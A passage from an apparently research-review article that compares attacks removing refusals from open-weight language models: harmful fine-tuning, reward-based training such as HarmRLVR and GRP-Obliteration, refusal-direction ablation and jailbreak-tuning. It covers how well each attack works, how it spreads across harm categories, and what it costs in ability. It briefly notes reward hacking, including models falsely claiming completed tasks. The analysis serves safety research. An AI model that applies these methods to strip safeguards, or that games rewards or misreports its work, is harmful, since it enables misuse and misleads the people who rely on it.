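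Suppose a model, if it complied, would word its answer in one of three ways, and the judge scores all three equally. Training on these scores favors none of the wordings, so it can make compliance more likely without much change to how the model writes. Training the model to imitate an example in a fourth wording, one it would almost never use, changes its writing more, because that wording has to become more likely even though it is no more harmful than the others.

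Researchers measure such changes with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost intact, while imitation weakened them. The divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its older abilities a model lost. It explained 96% of the variation in this loss in a toy experiment with handwritten digits and 71% in the language models.

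Further experiments suggested that the reason was the source of the answers. Methods that trained on the model's own answers preserved more than methods that used fixed ones, whether or not they also learned from bad answers. In the toy experiment, imitation could do better than reinforcement learning if the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the model already tended to give. Imitating the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved about as much as reinforcement learning itself. So how much imitation disrupts a model depends on how far the examples are from the model's own behavior, and an attacker who takes answers from another source has little reason to choose answers close to that behavior.

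Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for diverging from the original model, so they also tested whether the penalty alone explained the smaller losses. Removing it made little difference in most of their comparisons. Imitating correct answers that the model had written before training was not enough to prevent losses, but collecting fresh answers on each pass through the data helped considerably. Their tests of older skills included two on safety, so reinforcement learning for an ordinary purpose may also cause fewer accidental losses of refusal. However, their main measure averages the safety tests with others, such as mathematics, so it does not settle this.

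Neither study trained models to be harmful. The closest direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured how far attacked models diverged from the originals. On harmful requests, the divergence was 0.18 after imitation and 0.03 after reward training. On ordinary tasks, it was 0.13 and 0.02. If these figures are averages over tokens, a model could go from refusing to complying with a divergence of only 0.03 because the attack mainly changes the few tokens that decide between refusing and answering. The original model would have assigned high probability to the rest of the answer once it had begun.

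These findings suggest that harmful reinforcement learning should damage general ability less than harmful fine-tuning does. A later section covers the measurements, which mostly fit this prediction but differ between model families.

### What the judge can and cannot reward

In reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. The judge scores the text of an answer without trying out the instructions, and may be unable to tell whether they are correct. A confident, detailed and useless answer can therefore earn the same reward as one that works. Developers call it reward hacking when a model learns to get high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure.

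In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) adjusted their judge to resist common forms of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues saw a crude form of reward hacking when they tried a related method that has no judge and learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The resulting model often repeated the harmful request instead of giving a substantive answer. The models that Kabir and Tiganj trained by reward had a subtler problem, as their outputs included false claims of having completed tasks that the models had no means of doing (see the section on whether the answers are useful).

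Imitation training is limited by the quality of its examples. An attacker who has accurate answers can use it to teach the model accurate content, including content the model did not know, whereas reward training can only select among answers the model can already produce.

### Two attacks by reward

Liu and colleagues used their method, HarmRLVR, to train five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 64 harmful requests without answers. The name refers to "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a term normally used when a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, but here the reward came from a judge model instead. After training, the models' replies averaged 4.94 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, and 96.01% received the top score. For Llama-3 8B, the share was 96.9%, compared with 84.3% after harmful fine-tuning on the same requests.

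These final scores came from a different model than the training judge, which makes it less likely that the attacked models had only learned one judge's quirks. But both judges were language models reading text, so they could make the same mistakes. One of the five attacked models had received no dedicated safety training. Before the attack, it already gave top-scoring harmful replies to between a quarter and a third of requests, so the attack had fewer refusals to remove.

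GRP-Obliteration, developed by Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, reduced the training data to a single request, for a fake news article that could cause panic. They applied it to 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They multiplied each model's rate of harmful compliance by the share of its general ability that it retained, so an attack that broke the model would score poorly. The average score was 79% with the single request and 81% with a larger set, compared with 69% for ablation.

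The comparison with ablation is not entirely even, because the researchers adjusted their own training for each model family but used ablated models that other people had published, which vary in quality. The results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, are also more mixed. Ablation had higher success rates on three of the five harmfulness tests, at 96% to 98% against 91% to 96% for the single-request attack. The single-request attack did better on the other two, with 93% against 70% on one and 46% against 18% on StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT grades more than compliance, so its result fits the idea that reward training selects for fuller answers. But this is only one model, and its ablated version may have been poor.

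### How training on one kind of harm spreads to others

A model trained to comply with one kind of harmful request mostly stops refusing other kinds too. GPT-OSS-20B originally complied with 13% of the requests in a test covering 44 categories, and much of that compliance was in milder categories such as medical advice. After training on the single fake news request, it complied with 93% of the requests overall and at least 60% in every category, including violent crime and terrorism.

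Kabir and Tiganj examined the spread more systematically. They used harmful reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on eight requests from one of six categories, such as deception, privacy or violence and extremism. They tested every copy on 16 categories. Average harmfulness was about 4.6 out of 5, and the copies scored only slightly higher on the category they were trained on. The main exception was the copy trained on privacy violations, whose compliance spread less evenly. The reason is unclear, and with one training run per copy, the exception could be partly due to chance.

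The shared signals described in the previous section plausibly explain why compliance training spreads across subjects. If requests about fraud and weapons trigger refusal through much of the same mechanism, training that weakens the mechanism for one will weaken it for the other. The model already has the knowledge to answer both, so it needs no further examples. On this account, compliance training spreads for the same reason that deleting one direction can stop refusals on many subjects.

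An experiment with image generators fits this explanation. Russinovich and colleagues rewarded a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion for producing harmful images, using only sexual prompts. The share of harmful outputs rose from 56% to nearly 90% for sexual prompts, but it rose less, and less consistently, for violent and disturbing ones. The team suggests that safety training had partly suppressed the harmful concepts, or that the model had never learned some of them well. Removing a general tendency to avoid harmful images would then not be enough, because the model would still have to learn how to depict those concepts.

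Harmful compliance spreads less predictably when the training isn't intended to cause it. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data weakened refusals more in some categories of harmful request than in others, and the same categories tended to be worst affected in both models and with each dataset. They suggest that the original safety training may have covered those categories less thoroughly, or that the difference may come from the pretraining data. A developer who tests an adapted model on only a few kinds of harmful request could therefore miss the ones where its refusals have weakened most.

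## What each attack leaves of the model's sense of harm

Harm recognition is a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not it then refuses. A model may answer a harmful request because its activations don't mark the request as harmful, or because they do but this no longer leads to a refusal. If an attack leaves harm recognition intact, a defender may be able to use it to detect harmful requests or restore refusals.

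The refusal direction can't show which of these has happened, because it comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. They chose these positions because chat models refused harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

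The team used a model's mistakes to distinguish its sense of harm from its decision to refuse. They found the typical activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which group the mistakes resembled. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they were closer to the answered harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that the first position mainly reflects harmfulness and the second mainly reflects what the model is about to do.

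Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the team needed another test to show that they do different things.

In one experiment, each request came with an added question asking whether it could cause harm, and the model was told to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

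The first result is stronger evidence because a direction that only produced refusal words would have pushed the model toward "No", and the answer moved the other way. The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer and the kind of word that the refusal direction promotes. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb changed "Certainly" to "No", which is a wrong answer about harm rather than a refusal. When a reader of their online summary raised a similar point, they replied that the direction mostly elicits words that express refusal, and that it would be worth studying whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

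According to the same summary, harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This is consistent with the previous section's explanation that the effect of compliance training spreads across subjects because the training weakens a shared refusal signal.

### Separate but connected

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated the signals by a different method in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified the attention heads that contribute most to refusal and recorded activations with those heads switched on and off. Let D be the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. The two directions are then approximately

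recognition = D(off)

refusal = D(on) − D(off)

Any difference that remains between harmful and other requests when the heads are off should be recognition. The second line isolates what the heads add only for harmful requests, since any effect they have on all requests cancels out.

The cosine similarity between these directions was about −0.9 in early layers and roughly that of two random vectors in deep ones. Wu and colleagues interpret the early layers as a reflex in which harm and refusal are tightly bound. But the second formula subtracts D(off), so some of that early opposition may come from the arithmetic. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Zhao and colleagues' two positions on the same Llama model and found that the directions were most alike in the middle layers. In both studies, the directions were close to independent in the late layers.

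Wu and colleagues then added each direction to the models' activations. They tested recognition on 100 ambiguous prompts, such as one about how to silence someone, which Llama normally treated as a question about noise. They tested refusal on two sets of ordinary harmless requests, none of which the models had refused before.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompts read as harmful after adding recognition | 42% | 74% | 96% |
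| Share of those harmful readings that led to a refusal | 9.5% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding refusal, first set | 96% | 42% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding refusal, second set | 64% | 6% | 28% |

Only Llama clearly shows what the paper's title describes. When the added signal made it classify a prompt as harmful, it usually wrote something dark and attached a warning, while Mistral and Qwen almost always refused. The refusal direction also had a strong effect only in Llama, although the paper describes the shifts as massive in general.

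Another experiment gives better evidence that recognition of harm cannot produce a refusal by itself. The team turned off the refusal heads and amplified the recognition signal over a wide range. The replies became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. Recognition therefore seems to lead to refusal through specific parts of the model, and an attack can break that connection without removing the recognition.

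An attack could also work by stopping the model from recognizing harm. Subtracting the refusal direction made the three models comply with 76% to 82% of the requests in one harmful set. Subtracting the recognition direction instead made Llama comply with 24%, Mistral with 98% and Qwen with 94%. On a second set of harmful requests, subtracting the refusal direction worked better in all three models. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to recognize harm to carry out a harmful request well. The Llama results fit that conclusion, but the Mistral and Qwen results on the first set are evidence against it.

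Jailbreak prompts also differ in which signals they suppress. Chua and colleagues found that a prompt giving Llama a new persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. A method that rewords the request did the opposite, and one that disguises the request as computer code suppressed both. At the start of the model's replies, the harmfulness signal was strong for the first two kinds of attack and weaker for the third. A refusal signal also appeared, but apparently too late to change the answer. So a model can begin writing a harmful answer before it registers the harm.

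### What ablation should leave

If the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of c, deleting the refusal direction leaves the harmfulness direction with √(1 − c²) of its length. Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of 0.1 in Llama 2, which would leave 99.5%. A similarity of 0.8 would leave only 60%. Deleting the refusal direction should therefore have little effect on the model's recognition of harm when the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and more when they overlap. The amount of overlap depends on the model and the layer.

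*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) plotted an ablated 1-billion-parameter Llama model's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the results fit this expectation. The two groups were clearly distinguishable before the model began to reply. After 128 tokens, the activations for harmful requests it had answered had moved toward the harmless group. The model had refused all the harmful requests whose activations remained distinct.

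This seems to conflict with the signal that Chua and colleagues saw returning during harmful answers, but the two measurements differ. Kuo and colleagues reduced each activation to two numbers that capture the largest differences between requests. An answer to a harmful request may resemble an ordinary answer in most respects, such as its format, and still carry a harm signal that those two numbers don't reflect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model refused several of the requests that moved toward the harmless group.

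### Comparing the three attacks in the same models

Kabir and Tiganj made the most direct comparison, altering separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by harmful fine-tuning, harmful reinforcement learning and ablation. Both kinds of training used 64 requests from the same source, and the refusal direction for ablation came from other requests.

They first checked that all the attacks had worked, using two sets of harmful requests not used to train the copies. The altered copies scored between about 4.6 and 5 on the 5-point harmfulness scale, while the original Qwen scored 1.04 on one set and 1.60 on the other. Because the copies were so closely matched in harmfulness, a failed attack can't explain any other differences between them. They then used four further tests to look for such differences.

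**Judging the request.** The researchers showed each copy a harmful request and, instead of having the copy respond, asked whether the request broke policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance. The copy chose from labeled options, and the researchers read its judgment from the probabilities it gave to each label, to avoid penalizing a copy that understood the question but formatted its answer badly.

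The copies trained by reinforcement learning judged how harmful the requests were much as the original models did, though they would carry out the same requests when asked directly. Fine-tuning made these judgments much worse in both model families. Ablation changed Llama's judgments little and made Qwen's worse, but less so than fine-tuning did.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. The test used only harmful requests, so a copy that gave every request a high harm rating would seem to recognize harm as well as one that could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The fine-tuned copies had also lost a good deal of general ability, which the next section covers, so they might have done badly on multiple-choice questions about any subject. Including harmless requests and questions on a neutral subject would have helped to test these explanations.

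A model that judges requests correctly may still describe its own behavior inaccurately. Kabir and Tiganj asked the copies whether they were more likely than a typical safe assistant to comply with harmful requests. In the examples they give, the Qwen copies altered by ablation and reinforcement learning rated their compliance at or below the typical level. The Llama copies altered in the same ways rated theirs above it, but so did the original Llama, so the Llama copies' answers are poor evidence that they could detect the effects of the attack.

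In the second test, Kabir and Tiganj gave each copy a short instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it and whether answering would enable harm. They report that this restrained the copies trained by reinforcement learning far more than the fine-tuned ones. Their explanation, based on the first test, is that reflection only helps if the copy can still recognize harm.

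The scores support this explanation, but less consistently than they should if it is correct. The figures differ between the revised paper and an earlier version, titled *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*.

| Model and attack | Harmfulness without and with reflection, earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 4.99 → 1.53 | 5.0 → 1.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 4.54 → 4.29 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
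| Llama, reinforcement learning | 4.98 → 2.56 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 4.83 → 4.78 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

The contrast holds for Qwen in both versions. For Llama, it is large in the earlier version but disappears in the revised one, where reflection lowered the fine-tuned copy's score by 2.4 points and the other copy's by 2.3. Either Llama kept some harm recognition after fine-tuning, or reflection can lower the score without harm recognition. For example, a damaged model might handle the longer prompt badly and give less usable answers, which a judge would also score as less harmful.

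Reflection also lowered the harmfulness of the ablated copies, moderately in Qwen and more in Llama. Like the ablated Llama-2 models that refused again when given their system prompt, these copies must have had some way of limiting harmful output other than the usual refusal signal.

For the third test, the researchers gave the original and altered models the same requests and used two methods to measure how similar the patterns in their activations were. Representational similarity analysis records how far apart each pair of requests is in one model's activations and checks whether the same pairs are close together in the other's. Centered kernel alignment makes a related comparison of the activations as a whole.

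Reinforcement learning left the models most like the originals on both measures, with most of the change in the later layers. Fine-tuning changed them most, across all layers. This roughly matches the previous section's prediction that training a model on its own answers disturbs it less than training it to imitate someone else's. Ablation's effects differed by model family, starting in much earlier layers in Llama than in Qwen.

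The measures summarize the whole arrangement of requests, so a small change in the part that drives refusal could greatly affect behavior while barely changing the score. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe, or even that its refusal signal works.

**Restoring the refusal direction.** The last test tries to repair each copy while it runs. Let a be the component of the altered copy's activation h along the refusal direction r, and let a₀ be the component in the original model on the same request. The repaired activation is

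h' = h + λ(a₀ − a)r

Setting λ to 1 restores the original component exactly, and higher values overshoot it. Everything perpendicular to r stays as it was.

In the toy model from the section on ablation, adding r back can undo ablation, but not fine-tuning that moves the activation in other directions. With r = (0.6, 0, 0.8), ablation turned the activation (5, 2, 5), whose component along r is 7, into (0.8, 2, −0.6), whose component is 0. Adding 7r restores (5, 2, 5). If fine-tuning had instead moved the activation to (2, 6, 1), whose component is 2, adding 5r would give (5, 6, 5). This restores the component along r, but the middle number is still 6 instead of 2, because r's middle number is 0 and adding any multiple of r leaves it unchanged.

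Kabir and Tiganj tried the repair at different layers and strengths and reported the best result for each copy, using random directions as a control. In both model families, the repair worked strongly on the ablated copies, partly on those trained by reinforcement learning and hardly at all on the fine-tuned ones. The success with ablation is close to what one would expect, since the repair puts back what the edit removed. The fine-tuning result is more informative, because the repair failed even at the best setting they found.

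The copies trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests along r than the fine-tuned copies did, whereas ablation removed nearly all of it. This helps explain why the repair after reinforcement learning was only partial, since restoring the missing part of a mostly intact signal can't change much. Kabir and Tiganj infer that reinforcement learning leaves the signal largely in place and changes how the model acts on it. That is a reasonable reading, but the repair test doesn't identify which parts of the model changed.

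### How far the comparison can be trusted

Kabir and Tiganj trained each kind of copy only once per model, with one random seed, so their results can't show how much of a difference between two copies comes from the attack and how much from chance. The Llama reflection score changed by more than two points between versions of the paper, which shows how much a single result can move, although the cause of that change is unclear.

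The researchers did not match the amounts of training either. Fine-tuning adjusted the weights in much larger steps than reinforcement learning did, which may partly explain why the fine-tuned copies changed more. Matching the copies on harmfulness doesn't solve this, because once a model scores near 5 out of 5, further training can change it without raising the score. A fairer comparison would stop each kind of training as soon as the model reached a fixed level of harmfulness.

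The similarity and repair results also lack a statistical test of whether the differences between attacks are larger than chance would produce. The best-supported finding is that fine-tuning does the most damage, because it appears in most of the tests and the research on imitation and reward independently supports it. There is weaker support for the finding that fine-tuning destroys the model's ability to recognize harm.

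### Fine-tuning attacks differ from one another

Whether fine-tuning damages harm recognition may depend on the training data. In *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), Leong, Cheng and colleagues compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2 7B Chat. One used ten harmful requests with compliant answers. The other used the ten harmless conversations from Qi and colleagues that train a model to be a completely obedient assistant. Both raised the average harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5, and the team analyzed copies with closely matched scores.

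They divided refusal into three stages: recognizing that a request is harmful, starting the reply with a refusal, and finishing it without giving harmful help. To trace the first stage in the original model, they paired harmful requests with nearly identical harmless ones, such as making a bomb and making a pie. They copied activations from the harmful request into the harmless one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the refusal. Information about the harmful words moved to the formatting tokens about a third of the way through the model's layers and reached the last token a little before the midpoint. Later layers turned it into a refusal. This agrees well with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness appears at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the formatting tokens.

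The team then computed a harmfulness direction from the original model's activations at the last token and tested how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in the attacked copies. After training on harmful answers, the separation was still clear in the middle layers but dropped sharply in the upper ones. After training on the obedient persona, it was almost the same as in the original. Training on harmful answers also moved the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones, while training on the persona moved both by about the same amount.

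Both attacks made refusal openings less likely, but through different parts of the model. For the third stage, the team started the reply with part of a refusal and let the model continue. Neither copy reliably stuck to the refusal. The obedient-persona copy did worse, almost always going on to give harmful content however long the partial refusal was. So this attack did the most damage to the model's ability to finish a refusal, even though it did the least to its recognition of harm. A system prompt encouraging safe behavior helped both copies a little.

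These results suggest that harmful fine-tuning doesn't have one characteristic effect. They also bear on two findings that appear to conflict. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests has "minimal impact" on its internal harmfulness signal, while Kabir and Tiganj found that such training badly damaged their models' judgments of harm.

Both can be true, because the studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues read the signal at the end of the request, before the formatting tokens. Kabir and Tiganj relied on the model's answers to questions, which depend on the signal reaching the output and on the model still being able to answer questions. Leong and colleagues' first attack falls between the two, because the signal forms normally and then fades in the upper layers. However, they looked for harm along the original model's direction, so they would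 have missed a signal that training had moved to another one. Differences in the models and in how hard each team trained them could also explain part of the disagreement. Reading the signal at several positions in one model during training would show whether harm recognition disappears early, along with the refusals, or only after the model has become fully compliant.

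## What each attack costs in general ability and coherence

The fine-tuned copies in the previous section judged harmful requests badly, but they had also become worse at most other things. Harmful fine-tuning usually reduces a model's general ability more than ablation does, and in one experiment a model lost nearly all of its ability to do arithmetic. The loss depends heavily on how the attacker trains the model, though, and ablation can also seriously reduce general ability.

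### Six models altered both ways

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) altered six models by jailbreak-tuning and, separately, by ablation. Three were chat models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the other three were related reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. He tested every version on harmful requests and on seven standard tests of ability, covering school science, common sense, academic subjects and instruction following. The instruction-following test sets requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

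The table shows the share of 323 harmful requests that each version refused. The last two columns show how far each version's ability scores fell on average, as a percentage of the original scores.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after jailbreak-tuning | Refusals after ablation | Ability lost to jailbreak-tuning | Ability lost to ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
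| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

On average, jailbreak-tuning lowered the models' original scores by 13.4%, and ablation lowered them by 2.2%. Each attack removed more refusals than the other in three of the six models, so the larger drop from jailbreak-tuning isn't explained by it removing more refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B and both 14-billion-parameter models, the ablated version refused less often than the jailbreak-tuned one and kept more of its ability.

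Jailbreak-tuning reduced instruction following the most. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score from 79.9% to 30.9%, and the average loss across the six models was about 42% of the original score. The average loss on the other six tests was just under 9%. Ablation left instruction-following scores within one point of the original in five models and raised the sixth model's score by three points.

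Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the exception. It lost more ability from ablation than from jailbreak-tuning, and ablation also removed few of its refusals. The loss from jailbreak-tuning may look small partly because the original model scored only 38.0% on instruction following, less than half the related chat model's score, and so had less to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because even without the instruction-following test, ablation reduced ability by about 6.5% and jailbreak-tuning by about 3.0%.

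Ablation's other large loss was also in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Its instruction following improved slightly after ablation, which hides part of the damage in its overall score. On the other six tests it lost about 7.1%, nearly as much as the 8.0% it lost to jailbreak-tuning. Both reasoning models lost the most on school science questions.

Halloran does not explain why ablation did more damage in these two models. The reason may be that the usual method looks for the refusal direction just before the model starts writing. At that point a chat model is about to answer or refuse, but a reasoning model is about to start reasoning, so the direction may capture something other than refusal. The third reasoning model lost only 1.1%, so this explanation would not apply to every reasoning model.

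### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Kabir and Tiganj ran ability tests on the copies described in the previous section, all of which complied almost fully with harmful requests. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages. The last row for each model is the average score on five tests.

| Model and test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Ablation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
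| Qwen, arithmetic word problems | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, programming | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, instruction following | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, graduate-level science | 35.4 | 35.9 | 34.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen, common sense and school science | 59.9 | 63.1 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama, arithmetic word problems | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama, programming | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
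| Llama, instruction following | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
| Llama, graduate-level science | 30.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama, common sense and school science | 68.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 50.6 |

The fine-tuned Llama could no longer do arithmetic or write working programs, but its score on graduate-level science fell by only 1.5 points. The original model had scored little better on that four-option multiple-choice test than the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The model also had to write a whole solution for arithmetic and programming, but nothing for the multiple-choice tests, where Kabir and Tiganj took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer.

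The fine-tuned Llama scored exactly zero on programming, which suggests that it had stopped producing code in a usable form, though it may still have been able to program. Formatting is less likely to explain the arithmetic score, because the scoring accepted answers written in different ways.

Ablation changed none of the 11 scores in either model by more than two points. Reinforcement learning also changed scores on the six harder tests by no more than about two points, but it raised Qwen's scores by 2 to 6 points and lowered Llama's by 1 to 6 on the five tests of common sense and school science. Training on 64 harmful requests is unlikely to have improved Qwen's common sense. These tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to ready-made answers, and training can shift those probabilities without changing how well the model reasons, so Llama's lower scores may not reflect a real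 loss of ability either.

These results fit the prediction that training on a model's own answers does less damage than imitation. They don't clearly show whether reinforcement learning or ablation does less damage, because the two did about equally well on the harder tests.

Dombrowski and colleagues also found that fine-tuning caused damage that didn't show up on a multiple-choice test. They asked Llama-3 models of different sizes 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model grade the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while ablation hardly changed them. Neither attack had much effect on scores on the multiple-choice knowledge test that the team used to calculate the safety gap. That test only compares the probabilities of A to D as the model's first token, so a model can score well even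 if it can't write a good answer.

With only 100 trivia questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, though a loss of 30 points is too large to explain that way. The judge may also have marked answers down for being brief or badly worded as well as for being wrong, so the grades don't show how much knowledge the fine-tuned models had lost.

### What happens when the attacker limits the damage

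An attacker who wants a capable model can try several versions of an attack and discard those that damage the model's abilities too much. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) simulated this with nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and each attack that involved training, they tried 40 combinations of settings. They discarded any that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. From the rest, they kept the version with the highest StrongREJECT score.

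One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Every model scored at least 0.74 under at least one attack.

Jailbreak-tuning therefore looks much more effective here than in Halloran's study. Hossain and colleagues mention ablation as a threat, but they did not test it. Of their nine attacks, six trained the model on harmful answers, two trained it on harmless text, and one optimized a numerical prompt without changing the weights. Their results show that jailbreak-tuning usually beats other kinds of training, but not whether it beats ablation.

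The study shows that harmful fine-tuning need not cause a severe loss of knowledge. Under its 10% limit on lost ability, the strongest attack on each undefended model of 7 to 8 billion parameters still scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on StrongREJECT. Hossain and colleagues also chose settings without that limit, looking only for the most harmful replies. With those settings, fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, because each question has ten options.

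A limit on how far one test score may fall can miss damage to other abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases. That doesn't mean those abilities are safe when the MMLU-Pro score holds up. In Halloran's tests of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, jailbreak-tuning cut the score on a related test of academic subjects by only 7% but cut instruction following by 37%. A model with similar losses might pass a limit based on MMLU-Pro alone.

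Ability also affects the StrongREJECT score, because specific and convincing answers score higher. After harmful attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less detailed and less convincing. A low score after an attack can therefore mean that the model is weak rather than that its safety training still works.

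Fine-tuning also doesn't have to make replies incoherent. Kabir and Tiganj describe their fine-tuned models as often confused when asked about things that don't exist. But Hossain and colleagues read ten replies to harmful requests from each of eight models, before and after harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, and classed 12 of the 80 replies as incoherent before the attack and one afterwards. Nine of those 12 came from two models, so this isn't evidence that fine-tuning generally makes models more coherent.

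### Where the damage comes from

Two results suggest that learning to comply is not the main cause of the damage. The model copies that Kabir and Tiganj trained with reinforcement learning complied with harmful requests as fully as the fine-tuned copies, but kept nearly all of their ability on the harder tests. Dombrowski and colleagues found that trivia scores fell after fine-tuning on harmless data as well as harmful data, so the harmful content can't be the whole explanation.

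While reproducing a defense, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a harmless mixture of questions and answers as a check. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from about 45% to 3%, which is worse than guessing. When the prompt included worked examples, the model repeated the answer to one of them instead of answering the new question. Ordinary training with unsuitable data or settings can therefore ruin a model without teaching it to do anything harmful.

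Excessive training is one likely cause of the loss in general ability. Once a model reliably complies, further training mostly teaches it to copy the wording of the examples, and the cross-entropy loss does not penalize a decline in its arithmetic or its ability to follow instructions.

This is consistent with what Kabir and Tiganj saw during training. The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept their abilities, while the fine-tuned copies lost more ability as they became more compliant. Stopping fine-tuning early left the copies noticeably less compliant than those trained by reinforcement learning, and continuing damaged them further. Part of the fine-tuned copies' loss of ability may also come from the larger training steps mentioned in the previous section.

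The training data are another likely cause, especially in Halloran's study. Only 2% of his jailbreak-tuning examples were harmful. The other 98% were passages from books, which train a model to continue prose. This could explain why instruction following suffered most, since a model trained this way may ignore a word limit or a required format. But Halloran did not train a model on the book passages alone, so we can't tell from his results how much of the loss they caused.

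Book passages don't always do this much damage. When Hossain and colleagues trained models only on such text and applied their 10% limit, the models gave harmful answers more readily and their MMLU-Pro scores fell only slightly. Halloran also fine-tuned his ablated models on 243,000 ordinary instructions and answers, using much smaller steps than in jailbreak-tuning. This restored some refusals without greatly reducing general ability. The damage to his jailbreak-tuned models therefore probably came from unsuitable data combined with heavy training.

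Halloran also optimized ablation more carefully than jailbreak-tuning. He tested many candidate directions for ablation on each model and chose the one that worked best, but he used the same jailbreak-tuning settings on every model. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a similar search would have found less damaging settings for jailbreak-tuning.

Harmful fine-tuning may still cause some unavoidable loss of ability. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed their limit on lost ability from 10% to 20%, they found settings that produced more harmful replies, with the largest gains in two small Qwen3 models. Getting the most compliance can therefore mean losing some ability. But across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT scores were only loosely related. Their rank correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean that the attacks that raised harmfulness most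 always reduced ability most.

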